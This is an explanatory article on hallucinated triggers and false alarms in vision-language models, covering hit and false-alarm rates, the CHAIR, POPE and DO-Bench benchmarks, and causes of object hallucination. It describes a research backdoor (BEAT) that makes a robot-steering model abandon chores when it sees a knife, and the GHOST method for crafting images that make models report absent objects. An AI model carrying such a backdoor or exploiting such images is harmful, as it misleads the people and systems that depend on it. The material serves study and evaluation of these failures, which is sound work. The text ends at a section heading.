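# Hallucinated triggers and false positives in multimodal models

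## What a hallucinated trigger is

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Some VLMs are given a rule that depends on what the image shows, such as warning the site office if a worker stands too close to a digger, or stopping the robot if a child walks into view. The visual condition in such a rule is its trigger. A hallucinated trigger is one that the model judges to be present although the image does not show it. Models also act without their trigger for other reasons, which require different fixes.

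A simple example comes from *BEAT*, in which Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a VLM that steers a simulated household robot through chores to drop the chore whenever a knife comes into view, pick up the knife and put it on the sofa. In a scene that contains no knife, the model writes "I see a knife in the environment", adds that this satisfies its knife rule, and issues the robot's next command.

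### From image to words to action

A VLM first cuts the image into small squares called patches. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introductory text, gives 16 by 16 pixels as an example. A neural network called the vision encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers. It also passes information between patches, so the numbers for one patch partly reflect its surroundings.

According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels wide. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 "visual tokens", and a final projection step converts the tokens into the format that the language model uses for words. Each visual token therefore represents a square 56 pixels wide, and a small knife at the back of a kitchen may fit inside one of these squares. The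 *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence for a newer model built on Qwen3.5, in which merging each block of s × s patches into one token reduces N patches to N/s² tokens.

The language model receives the visual tokens and the text of the prompt as one sequence, and writes its answer by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can write "knife" when the image contains no knife, if the visual tokens, the prompt and the answer so far together make that word likely. No step in this design checks the word against the image before the model outputs it.

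A program around the model then turns its text into movement. Zhan and colleagues write the robot's choice as a_t ~ π(· | q, h_t, v_t), meaning that the action at step t is drawn from the model's distribution, given the user's instruction q, the history h_t and the current camera frame v_t. In the knife experiment, the model must answer under the headings observation, thought and action. The program runs the single command under "action", such as `move(obj)` or `grasp(obj)`, the simulator returns feedback and a new frame, and the loop repeats.

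Each step removes the old frame from the record but keeps the model's written observation. Once the model has reported a knife, it can read that report at later steps but no longer has the image that would contradict it. The robot could then turn and drive around because of the knife, but it could never complete the plan, because grasping requires the identifier that the simulator attaches to each task-related object in view, and an absent knife has none. A count of completed actions would miss this behavior. Zhan and colleagues count the written reasoning instead.

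### The four outcomes

A conditional behaviour is one that should occur when its trigger is present and not otherwise. An operator can ask for it in the prompt, or a developer can train it into the model. A backdoor is a hidden conditional behaviour that someone put into the model during training. Each occurrence of the behaviour is called an activation, or firing. This is different from a network's internal activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers. An activation when the trigger is absent is called a spurious activation, or false alarm, whatever the cause.

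A trigger can also be a spatial relation, such as a worker being inside or close to an excavator's working zone. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) made two versions of each of 355 construction scenes by pasting in the same cut-out worker, once near the excavator and once far from it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open VLM, then had to label each image HAZARD or SAFE. Its answers included true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

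| | Fires (answers HAZARD) | Does not fire (answers SAFE) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger present** (worker near, 355 images) | Hit: 300 | Miss: 55 |
| **Trigger absent** (worker far, 355 images) | False alarm: 263 | Correct rejection: 92 |

The hit rate is the share of trigger-present inputs on which the behaviour fires, here 84.5%. The false-alarm rate is the same share for trigger-absent inputs, here 74.1%. Testing this model only on images of workers in danger would have missed the false alarms and made it look fairly good. The other model Zhou tested, InternVL3.5-8B, answered HAZARD on all 710 images, so it has a perfect hit rate but is useless as an alarm because it also flagged every safe image.

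Models can also miss real objects more often than they report non-existent ones. *Dive into the Scene* (2026) checked what models reported in a navigation environment and found that a compressed version of the same Qwen model missed objects in 46.6% of samples and reported non-existent ones in 2.3%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 23.8% and 4.6%. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but a false-alarm rate clearly depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model.

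### Kinds of spurious activation

The knife in the knifeless room looks like pure invention. This is the usual sense of "hallucination" in the field: *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes it as the assertion of visual content that the input image does not contain. When the content is an object, the term is object hallucination. (A mirage goes one step further, to a confident description of an image that nobody supplied.)

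Invention is hard to establish, though, because the model may have misidentified a real object. *VOPE* (2025) looked at which parts of the image LLaVA-1.5, an older open VLM, drew on as it wrote each word. When the model named a bowl that was not there, it put a lot of weight on one wrong region, where it had apparently mistaken another object for a bowl. These weights are only rough evidence of what drives an answer, but some apparent inventions are probably misrecognitions of real objects.

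*PVFH-Bench* (2026) gives a clear example of misrecognition. The question presupposed a magazine, but the image showed a folded newspaper. The model first hedged ("a newspaper or a large magazine") and then reasoned as if the magazine were there.

In the best-known case outside the laboratory, Omnilert's gun-detection system raised a false alert on 20 October 2025 about a student with a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. According to a lawsuit covered in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%. The product is a dedicated gun detector and may not contain a VLM, but the error is of the same kind. Maryland's inspector general for education blamed a combination of the student's hand movements, the object's position and its reflective surface.

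Some of Omnilert's other alerts in the county concerned replica weapons. A replica is a near-miss, an input that resembles the trigger without meeting the condition. Zhou's distant workers are also near-misses, because the worker and the excavator are both in the picture but too far apart to meet the condition. When the worker was edited out of the same scenes, Qwen answered HAZARD on 11.0% of them. A test whose only trigger-absent images were scenes without workers would have found a false-positive rate about one-seventh of the rate with a worker standing well clear.

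Suppose a rule says "raise the alarm if you see a weapon", and the camera shows a kitchen knife beside some onions. The model may describe the scene perfectly and still raise the alarm because it counts any knife as a weapon. It has identified the objects correctly but misinterpreted the condition. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes "perceptual" hallucinations, which are claims about absent content, from "semantic" ones, which get the relationships, attributes or interpretation of visible content wrong. The knife case could be classed as semantic, but the dispute is over what "weapon" means, and whoever wrote the rule may be partly at fault. If they never decided whether kitchen knives count, there is no fact about whether the alarm was spurious.

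Finally, a behaviour can fire with no sign that the model made a judgement about the trigger. The clearest examples come from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are related to VLMs but produce robot movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a scene and told the robot to pick it up. The gripper closed on the air where the bottle usually stood. The robot still made nearly the same movements when the instruction was replaced by a string of random letters. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) swapped the requested object with another one, and five of six VLAs closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training.

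The first robot may not be "seeing" a bottle, though some of the literature comes close to describing such failures that way. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines a "grasp hallucination" as the gripper closing in free space without touching its target. This definition covers only behaviour, so it fits both a robot that wrongly registers a bottle and one that replays a memorised movement without registering anything.

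A trigger is hallucinated if the model invents the triggering content or mistakes something else for it. A near-miss counts only if the model takes it for the real thing. For example, a replica gun counts if the model judges it to be a working gun, but not if the model identifies it as a replica and reports it anyway. A trigger is not hallucinated if the model describes the image correctly but reads the condition too loosely, or if it fires without making a judgement. All of these cases are false alarms, so a count of false alarms cannot distinguish between them.

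### Perception error and policy error

Hallucinated triggers are perception errors: the model wrongly judges that the trigger is present. A policy error is an activation that occurs although the model judged the trigger absent. For inputs without the trigger, the false-alarm rate is the sum of the two routes:

P(fire) = P(judged present) × P(fire | judged present) + P(judged absent) × P(fire | judged absent)

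P(judged present) is the rate of hallucinated triggers, and P(fire | judged present) is how often the model acts on them. A low P(fire | judged present) is not reassuring, since a model that doesn't act on false detections may well fail to act on true ones. P(judged absent) is 1 − P(judged present), so it includes cases where the model makes no judgement. P(fire | judged absent) is how often the behaviour fires in all of those remaining cases.

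Some invented numbers show why the split is useful. Suppose a model judges the trigger present on 5% of trigger-free images and fires on 90% of those, and fires on 2% of the images where it judges the trigger absent. The false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.064, and hallucinated triggers account for about 70% of it. Eliminating them would cut the rate to 2%. If the model instead fired on 20% of the images where it judges the trigger absent, the false-alarm rate would be 23.5%, and eliminating hallucinated triggers would cut it only to 20%.

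The Kenwood incident had both kinds of error, if the detector, the staff and the police count as a single system. The detector sent its alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images, seen no threat and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal, who according to the lawsuit had not registered the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer about the original alert. The armed response began when the first officer arrived at 7:23, about 17 minutes after the reviewers had judged that there was no gun.

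The identity is a theorem of probability and holds for any model. Its empirical content depends entirely on how one measures "judged". "Judges" and "believes" refer to something an experimenter can record, such as a sentence in the model's reasoning, its answer to a direct question, or a readout from its internal activations. These measures can disagree. Neither word implies that the model experiences anything.

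The choice changes how many of Zhou's false alarms count as perception errors. Zhou trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the model's internal activations, to detect the worker, the excavator and the distance between them. In 154 of Qwen's 263 false alarms (58.6%), the probes registered both objects and correctly read "far", so these look like policy errors. In another 47 (17.9%), the distance probe wrongly read "near", which makes them perception errors in the sense above. Zhou reserves that label for 22 cases (8.4%) in which a probe failed to register the worker or the excavator, but failing to register somebody is not the same as judging that they are in danger. The remaining 40 fell into a residual class.

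There are reasons to doubt the 58.6% figure. The distance probe was right about three quarters of the time on the edited images but no better than chance on ordinary photographs. Zhou also acknowledges that a probe can find information the model never uses. When asked directly whether a worker was visible, Qwen said yes for only 54.6% of the far images, yet it answered HAZARD on 74.1% of them. So on at least 19% of those images, it warned of danger to a worker whose presence it did not confirm. If one instead takes the word HAZARD itself as the model's judgement, every false alarm is a perception error by definition, and the identity no longer separates false alarms into different kinds.

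Studies that don't use probes also support a gap between what a model sees and what it decides. In *SafeGesture* (2026), GPT-4o recognised hand gestures 98.4% of the time but judged their safety meaning correctly only 53.3% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL, the other strong recogniser in the test, overstated the danger on 33.1% of items and understated it on 1.9%. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) argues against the common view that most VLM errors are failures of sight. It tested models on questions that could refer to more than one thing in the image. Even when told to list the visible candidates first, four of five models committed to a single answer in 48.9% to 85.0% of cases. Those experiments tested ambiguous questions, not triggers, so they make policy error plausible for triggers but don't measure it.

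Comparing a model's judgement with its action requires recording both on the same input. *VLAN* (2026) does this for navigation by checking whether each model names the right obstacle and whether its planned movement succeeds. Qwen2.5-VL-3B named the obstacle correctly but failed to act properly in 23.3% of runs. Llama-3.2-11B misnamed the obstacle but still moved past it successfully in 20.1% of runs, so a correct action does not prove that the judgement was correct.

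The question used to elicit a model's judgement about a trigger has to spell out the condition as its author meant it. When asked "is there a weapon?", the model in the kitchen example answers yes because it interprets "weapon" loosely, and this answer can be mistaken for a hallucination. If the question is instead whether anyone is holding a gun or threatening someone with a blade, the model can answer no, which shows that the alarm was a policy error.

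## How reports of absent objects are measured

Researchers measure object hallucination in two main ways. They either have a model describe an image freely and count the objects it mentions that are not in the image, or ask it yes/no questions about objects that are present or absent. Both methods estimate how often a model judges an absent object to be present, which is one term in the false-alarm formula above, but they don't test what the model would do next.

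### Counting objects in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the older measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has one version for objects and one for whole captions:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

In one of their examples, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a photograph with no bench. The caption mentions three objects and one is absent, so its CHAIR_i is 1/3 and its CHAIR_s is 1. A second model left out the bench and scored 0 on both. The caption with the bench still scored higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones, by 0.87 to 0.54.

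To compute CHAIR, a program searches a model's caption for 80 types of object from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. A list of synonyms lets it count "player" as a person, for example. An object counts as present if it appears in COCO's labels or in the captions people wrote for the same photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because people leave objects out of captions and the labels miss things that people would call a "table". Captioning models from 2018 hallucinated an object in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions.

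CHAIR_i divides the number of absent objects a model mentions by the number of all objects it mentions, so it is not a false-alarm rate. The model gets no credit for absent objects it correctly leaves out, and it can improve its score by writing less. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared two prompts on LLaVA, an early open VLM. When the prompt asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", captions grew by about 40%, and the share with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%.

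CHAIR also counts every mention of an object as a claim that the object is there. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, separated the two. They collected 25,497 object mentions from five VLMs' descriptions of COCO images. GPT-4o judged from the text alone whether each mention asserted that the object was present, and COCO's labels settled whether it was. Four kinds of mention assert nothing:

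- negations ("no cars are visible")
- hedges ("possibly a remote control")
- purposes ("a bench for people to sit on")
- depictions ("a painting of a ship")

When a model mentioned an object without asserting that it was present, CHAIR counted the mention as a hallucination about half the time. This hardly mattered for LLaVA-1.5, which rarely made such mentions and hallucinated in 28.2% of its claims. The four newer models hallucinated in only 5.7% to 8.9% of their claims but hedged and negated more, so such mentions made up 28% to 37% of the hallucinations CHAIR counted for them. THRONE, a later measure that uses a language model as the judge, handled most negations correctly but still counted 55% to 62% of hedges as hallucinations.

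The same mistake is easy to make with triggers. Someone who searches a robot's written reasoning for the word "knife" will count "there is no knife here" as a report of a knife. Hedges are harder to classify, since "possibly a gun" might be enough to justify an alarm. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that whether a hedge counts as a claim is a matter of convention.

### Asking yes or no

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a more stable alternative to CHAIR. They took 500 COCO images and asked six questions about each, in the form "Is there a car in the image?" Three questions concern objects in the image and three concern absent ones. There are three versions of the test, with 3,000 questions each, which differ only in how Li and colleagues chose the absent objects:

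- **Random:** any objects the image lacks.
- **Popular:** the most common objects in the dataset that the image lacks.
- **Adversarial:** the missing objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the image, such as a refrigerator for a kitchen scene.

If a "yes" counts as an activation, POPE gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the original test, had a hit rate of 93% to 94% on all three versions. Its false-alarm rate, calculated from the published accuracy and recall, was 16.5% on random objects, 31.2% on popular ones and 44.6% on adversarial ones. As with Zhou's construction scenes, the rate depends heavily on which trigger-absent cases are chosen.

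Some of the other models answered "yes" to almost every question. On the adversarial version, LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1% of questions and MultiModal-GPT to all of them.

### A worked example

POPE's main score hides much of this bias. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, published the full counts for 17 newer open models. On the adversarial version, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO said "yes" to 1,439 of the 1,500 present objects and 506 of the 1,500 absent ones. The usual scores follow from these counts:

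- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (1,439 + 994) / 3,000 = 81.1%.
- Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right: 1,439 / (1,439 + 506) = 74.0%.
- Recall is another name for the hit rate: 1,439 / 1,500 = 95.9%.
- The share of "yes" answers is 1,945 / 3,000 = 64.8%, when the correct share is 50%.
- F1, POPE's main score, combines precision and recall: 2 × 0.740 × 0.959 / (0.740 + 0.959) = 83.5%.

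The table compares this model with PaliGemma-3B, a more cautious one, and with an imaginary model that always says "yes".

| | Always "yes" | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | PaliGemma-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 81.1% | 86.1% |
| Precision | 50.0% | 74.0% | 93.7% |
| Recall | 100% | 95.9% | 77.3% |
| F1 | 66.7% | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Share of "yes" | 100% | 64.8% | 41.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 100% | 33.7% | 5.2% |

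The two real models have almost the same F1 score, but one has more than six times the false-alarm rate of the other. F1 doesn't count correct rejections, so a model can still score well despite many false alarms if its hit rate is high. The last row is more useful for choosing a model to watch for weapons, but POPE papers usually leave it out.

The 66.7% floor also undermines some of the early evidence for POPE. Li and colleagues tried four wordings of the question on LLaVA and found that F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, while four wordings of the caption prompt moved CHAIR_i between 10.5% and 18.8%. But LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly every question, and a model that does this scores about 66.7% regardless of the wording.

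### Measuring the lean towards "yes"

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HALLUSIONBENCH*, added two direct measures of this bias to their test of 1,129 yes/no questions about charts, optical illusions, edited photographs and other images:

Yes percentage difference = (number of "yes" answers − number of questions whose correct answer is "yes") / all questions

False positive ratio = wrong answers that were "yes" / all wrong answers

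An unbiased model scores about 0 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second. In the original test, GPT-4V scored 0.06 and 0.58. LLaVA-1.5 leaned towards "yes", scoring 0.26 and 0.75. InstructBLIP leaned towards "no", scoring −0.13 and 0.38, although it had leaned towards "yes" on POPE, so the bias seems to depend on the questions as well as the model.

InternVL2.5-26B-MPO would score (1,945 − 1,500) / 3,000 = 0.15 and 506 / 567 = 0.89 on the adversarial questions above. The second figure has a different denominator from the model's false-alarm rate of 33.7%. Both measures describe the direction of a model's errors, not their number. A model with five wrong answers of each kind scores 0 and 0.5, and so does a model with 500 of each. Signal detection theory measures the two separately, using sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c).

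### Errors in the tests

POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, many of which are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck all 500 images. They found that 9.3% of the official "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. Where "yes" was wrong, the original annotators had often mislabelled a similar object, such as a scooter as a motorcycle, so POPE marked models correct for making the same mistake. Where "no" was wrong, the annotators had usually overlooked something small or hidden, such as a person behind glass.

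With corrected labels, most models' false alarms on the random version nearly doubled. InternVL2.5-26B's false alarms rose from 60 to 111, and the model fell from first to tenth place on average F1. On the adversarial version, false alarms fell slightly, probably because objects that often appear with the visible ones were sometimes in the image after all.

Wrong labels matter most when a system makes few real mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single look at the image. On POPE, 234 of these answers counted as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 were excluded as ambiguous, and 56 were real errors.

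The program that reads a model's answers can also introduce errors. Many evaluation scripts compare the scores a model gives its tokens for "yes" and "no", but a model may have several tokens for each word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined a script that compared two tokens LLaVA-1.5 never produced in 9,000 answers. On the adversarial version of POPE, the script read 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes". F1 dropped by only 6.1 points, but the false-alarm rate rose from 12.1% to 56.1%. They could not establish whether any published result used this comparison, but five of the six papers they surveyed reported improvements on the adversarial version smaller than 6.1 points, and none of the six described how the answers were read.

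POPE is also limited to COCO's 80 types of object, which include knives but not guns. PaliGemma-3B does very well on the random version, with false alarms on only 11 of 1,500 absent objects (0.7%). In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched a huge collection of web images for the model's false alarms, using 380 types of object. For each type, they adjusted an image generator until PaliGemma reported the object in the generated image and a separate object detector did not. They then retrieved real photographs that resembled the generated images and kept those that produced the same disagreement. They found about 222,000 such photographs for PaliGemma, including pictures of beads in which it reported a leopard.

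Augustin and colleagues were looking for failures, so that number is not a rate. The errors are systematic, though, since similar images kept producing the same false report. A fixed camera facing such a scene could raise the same false alarm all day. Augustin and colleagues built DASH-B from some of their images, and it works like POPE but uses absent objects that are harder for models to rule out.

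### Tracing an error to its source

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, tried to separate errors of sight from errors caused by expectation. They generated 124 scenes, each with one object that is present but out of place. They then used an image editor to remove a second object that one would expect to find there. Each scene gives ten yes/no questions:

- Four questions ask about the present object, under increasing pressure from the prompt. The first is neutral, and the others begin with "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain" that the object is not in the image.
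- Four questions ask about the absent object at the same four levels, where the pressure presumably runs towards "yes".
- Two neutral questions ask about the present object again, after cropping the image to the object's surroundings and then to the object itself.

Two scores summarise the answers. PerceptionAbility is 100 minus the average percentage of misses on the two cropped images. PriorRobust is 100 × (1 − (A + B)/2), where A and B are roughly the average miss rate and false-alarm rate across the four pressure levels.

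| | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |

These figures appear to show that InstructBLIP recognizes objects about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 but agrees with almost anything in the prompt. The second conclusion is sound. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50 on PriorRobust, so InstructBLIP's score of 8.4 means that it was usually wrong about both objects.

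InstructBLIP's high PerceptionAbility score may partly reflect a tendency to answer "yes". The metric only counts misses, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100. InstructBLIP's precision and recall imply that it answered "yes" to about 93% of the questions about absent objects.

DO-Bench is also better at explaining misses than hallucinations, because Wang and colleagues cropped the image only when the object was present. When a model reports an absent object, their test can show that the prompt made this more likely, but it can't show whether the model also mistook something in the scene for the object. Cropping to the location the model gives for the object could help test this.

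### Scores of current models

No single test has replaced CHAIR and POPE. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still used both to evaluate a hallucination detector. Developers also still report HallusionBench scores. On that benchmark, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) puts its largest model 1.0 point ahead of GPT-5 and 6.3 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, but overall scores don't show which model leans towards "yes".

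Newer models can hallucinate more than older ones. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B had a hallucination rate of 14.0% on questions about whether an object exists, compared with 9.5% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Models also perform worse when the task involves several images. On the *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), 29 models averaged 36.1% accuracy, and the two best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, reached 64.4% and 63.1%.

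Strong models can differ widely on unusual images. *CDH-Bench* (2026) tests models on ordinary pictures and on ones that defy common sense, with questions about attributes, counts and relations. GPT-5.4 answered 93.3% of yes/no questions correctly on the ordinary pictures and 63.7% on the strange ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7% and 90.3%. These models date from early 2026 or before, so the scores may understate what the best current systems can do.

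### From a false report to an action

A POPE score is at best an estimate of P(judged present) for absent triggers. The false-alarm formula also includes P(fire | judged present) and P(fire | judged absent). None of these tests measures either, because they give the model no rule to follow and no action to trigger. Two models with the same POPE score could behave very differently if one checked again before acting and the other acted at once.

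An answer to a direct question also may not match what a model would notice during a task. Li and colleagues found that MiniGPT-4 said "yes" when asked about 961 of the 1,034 objects it had mentioned in its captions. Of the 1,445 objects to which it said "no", only 5 appeared in its captions. The two kinds of verbal report mostly agree, but a robot doing chores, unlike a model in this test, has not just received a question naming the object. The question can also influence the answer, especially if it presupposes that the object is there.

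A better hallucination score also doesn't guarantee better performance on other tests. In the same study, MiniGPT-4 scored higher than LLaVA on a version of POPE (72.5 to 66.6) but lower on general questions about the same set of images (38.7 to 50.5).

Presence questions also miss errors on triggers that depend on more than whether an object is present. For Zhou's distant workers, the correct answer to "Is there a worker in the image?" is "yes", so POPE would record no error.

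Finally, half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, whereas most triggers are rare. If a trigger appeared in one image out of 100, and InternVL2.5-26B-MPO kept the hit rate and false-alarm rate from the worked example, its precision would fall from 74% to less than 3%. About 97 of every 100 alarms would be false.

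## Why a model reports something the image does not show

A model can report an absent object for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. Other objects in the scene may make the model more likely to name one that usually appears with them. The text it has already written may require some object to come next. The vision encoder may mistake part of the image for the object. Or the encoder may pass on accurate information that the language model doesn't use. Experiments give some support to all four explanations, but most used small open models, and the most careful work on unused information concerns objects that were in the image.

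### Objects that usually occur together

Most kitchens have a refrigerator, and a model can learn this from photographs, text or both. It may then report a refrigerator in a kitchen that has none. The POPE results fit this account, since InstructBLIP gave far more false alarms for objects that often appear with the visible ones than for randomly chosen objects. Zhou blames the same kind of association for the false warnings about workers standing far from an excavator.

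These results show that context affects what a model reports, but they don't show at which stage. *Learning to Look* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports a sheep in a picture of a dog on grassland. The model may have misperceived the dog, or it may have written "sheep" because the surrounding text made that word likely, whatever the picture showed. A better vision encoder would help only in the first case.

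To tell these cases apart, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, replaced the image with a blank grey one, kept the caption the model had already written, and checked whether the model would still predict the hallucinated object at the same point. If it did, they classed the hallucination as language-based. The test is useful but not decisive, because the caption may already contain a word such as "kitchen" that the model got from the real image. If the model still predicts a refrigerator after the image is replaced, the text was enough to produce the error, but the image may also have contributed.

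There is also evidence that language does not explain every false report. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examined yes/no questions about attributes such as colour and material. It found that the signal added by the real image predicted a false "yes" better than the model's leaning when the image carries no information. For colours and states, the model usually had reliable visual information but only a small margin between "yes" and "no", so moving the threshold helped. For materials, the visual signal was weak or favoured the wrong answer, and suppressing the model's prior leaning was not enough. Whole objects may behave differently from attributes, but a method that only suppresses this leaning would probably leave some false reports of objects too.

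### The sentence so far

A model writing a description has to continue what it has already written. *TruthPrInt* (Duan, Kong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an image that shows only a dog. Once the model has written that the dog is "running to", the sentence needs a destination. The model may then supply a house, a mistake that on this view began with the word "to".

Duan and colleagues also found that words the model chose with low confidence often come before hallucinated objects. In their repair method, when a detector flags an object, the system goes back to the word chosen with the least confidence earlier in the sentence, replaces it with the model's second choice, and lets the model continue from there. This outperformed competing methods on tests that included CHAIR and POPE, which suggests that earlier words contribute to hallucinations, although some of the gain must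 come from the detector, which decides when to go back.

*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's word choices with and without access to the image. The image affected word choice less as the text grew longer, and hallucinations came in clusters. Intervening early reduced the clustering. These results are consistent with one false object making the next more likely.

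Hallucinations may also appear late in captions because models describe large, obvious objects first and leave small ones, which are harder to recognise, until the end. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking models to start with the smallest and least obvious things in the image. Hallucinations then appeared much earlier in the captions. So some of the apparent effect of the amount of preceding text comes from the order in which models mention things.

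For a robot with a knife rule, this mechanism probably matters more at later steps than at the first. The model in *BEAT* begins each answer with its observation, so little of the answer comes before the word "knife". But the model can still read its observations from earlier steps, and if one mentions a knife that was never there, the next may well repeat it.

### Image features that resemble the object

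In *GHOST*, Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tried to create images that make a model report an object they don't contain, such as a knife. They started with ordinary COCO photographs, such as one of a banana on a plate, in which the object was absent and the model correctly said so.

GHOST works on a numerical summary of the photograph from CLIP, an encoder that represents images and texts in the same space. Starting from the original summary c₀, it searches for a new summary c that makes the following total as small as possible:

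L = −log P("yes" | question, c) + λ₁ · similarity(c, "a photo of a knife") + λ₂ · ‖c − c₀‖²

- The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it sees a knife. A small network translates c into the visual tokens that the model expects.
- The second term penalises summaries that resemble CLIP's representation of an actual knife.
- The third term keeps the new summary close to the original photograph.

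The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. An image generator then redraws the photograph to match c, making up to four attempts. GHOST keeps the result only if the model reports the object and a separate object detector does not. In the banana picture, the redrawn stem looked a little like the edge of a knife.

This worked on 29.9% of photographs for Qwen2.5-VL (2,816 of 9,423), 28.1% for LLaVA-1.6 and 32.4% for GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers. In one example, that model's written reasoning changed to justify the absent object. Images made for Qwen2.5-VL also misled GPT-4o 66.5% of the time, although GPT-4o was not used to make them. The two models must therefore respond to some of the same misleading features.

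The models had said the object was absent from the original photograph of nearly the same scene, so the general setting was not enough to produce the error without the edit. The edit may not always have worked by making something look like the object, because an edit can also add cues that make the object more expected. Yazdan Parast and colleagues describe the changes broadly as "subtle misleading cues".

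When people were asked whether the object was in the GHOST images, 89% of the responses said it was absent. The remaining 11% suggest that some of the images were ambiguous or did contain something like the object. GHOST looks for failures, so its success rates don't measure how often they happen by chance. Real images can have the same effect, as when PaliGemma reported leopards in photographs of beads. If a banana stem set off a knife alarm, that would be a misrecognition, and so a hallucinated trigger in the sense used here.

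### Evidence that reaches the language model but goes unused

The explanations so far assume that the language model lacks good visual information or has been misled by it. It could also receive the right information and answer wrongly anyway. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, a different team from the one behind POPE, set out the choice as two hypotheses:

- **Perception failure:** the visual evidence has degraded by the time the model forms an answer, so the model falls back on what it already knows.
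- **Utilisation failure:** the evidence is present inside the language model, but the model has no consistent way of deciding when to follow it.

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model lost a visual detail or kept it and failed to use it. To test this, Li and colleagues showed three small models pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. The models almost never counted the legs correctly. The researchers then trained an image generator to redraw each picture using only the model's final-layer values for the image. They trained it only on ordinary photographs, so it was unlikely to add an extra leg by itself. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found that the abnormal leg count had survived in 93.4% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and in 97.8% for both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B.

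This is strong evidence that the leg information was not lost on the way, but weaker evidence that the models computed the number of legs. The original pixels would pass the same test perfectly because they contain the extra leg, yet having them as input doesn't show that a model counted the legs. A model might keep a good picture of five legs without ever computing the number five. It might also compute the number but have it overridden by its knowledge of horses. Both are utilisation failures, and the redrawn pictures can't distinguish between them.

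The second experiment in *Seeing or Knowing?* tested whether models can follow the image when told to. It used 3,049 pictures that conflict with common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. For each picture, the model answered a question twice, once told to consider only the image and once told to ignore it. An example counted as correct only if the model favoured the right answer both times.

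| | Fact shown in an image | Same fact stated in a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence when told to | 45.7% | 73.9% |
| Ignores the evidence when told to | 68.9% | 69.5% |
| Does both on the same example | 14.7% | 43.4% |

On average, the six models could ignore a picture about as well as a sentence, but they were much worse at following a picture than a sentence. On questions about colour and size, they relied more on the image than on what they already knew. Training them on one of the five kinds of question raised the joint score for images from 14.7% to 52.7%. Adjusting internal activations along a single learned direction, without retraining, raised the score to 37.7%, while a random direction lowered it to 5.9%. The models therefore already had the information in a form they could use after a fairly simple change.

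Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to coarse properties such as colour, count and size, and accept that vision encoders lose fine textures and small objects. Perception failure therefore remains a good explanation for mistakes about details such as a small knife at the back of a kitchen.

### How much goes unused in ordinary photographs

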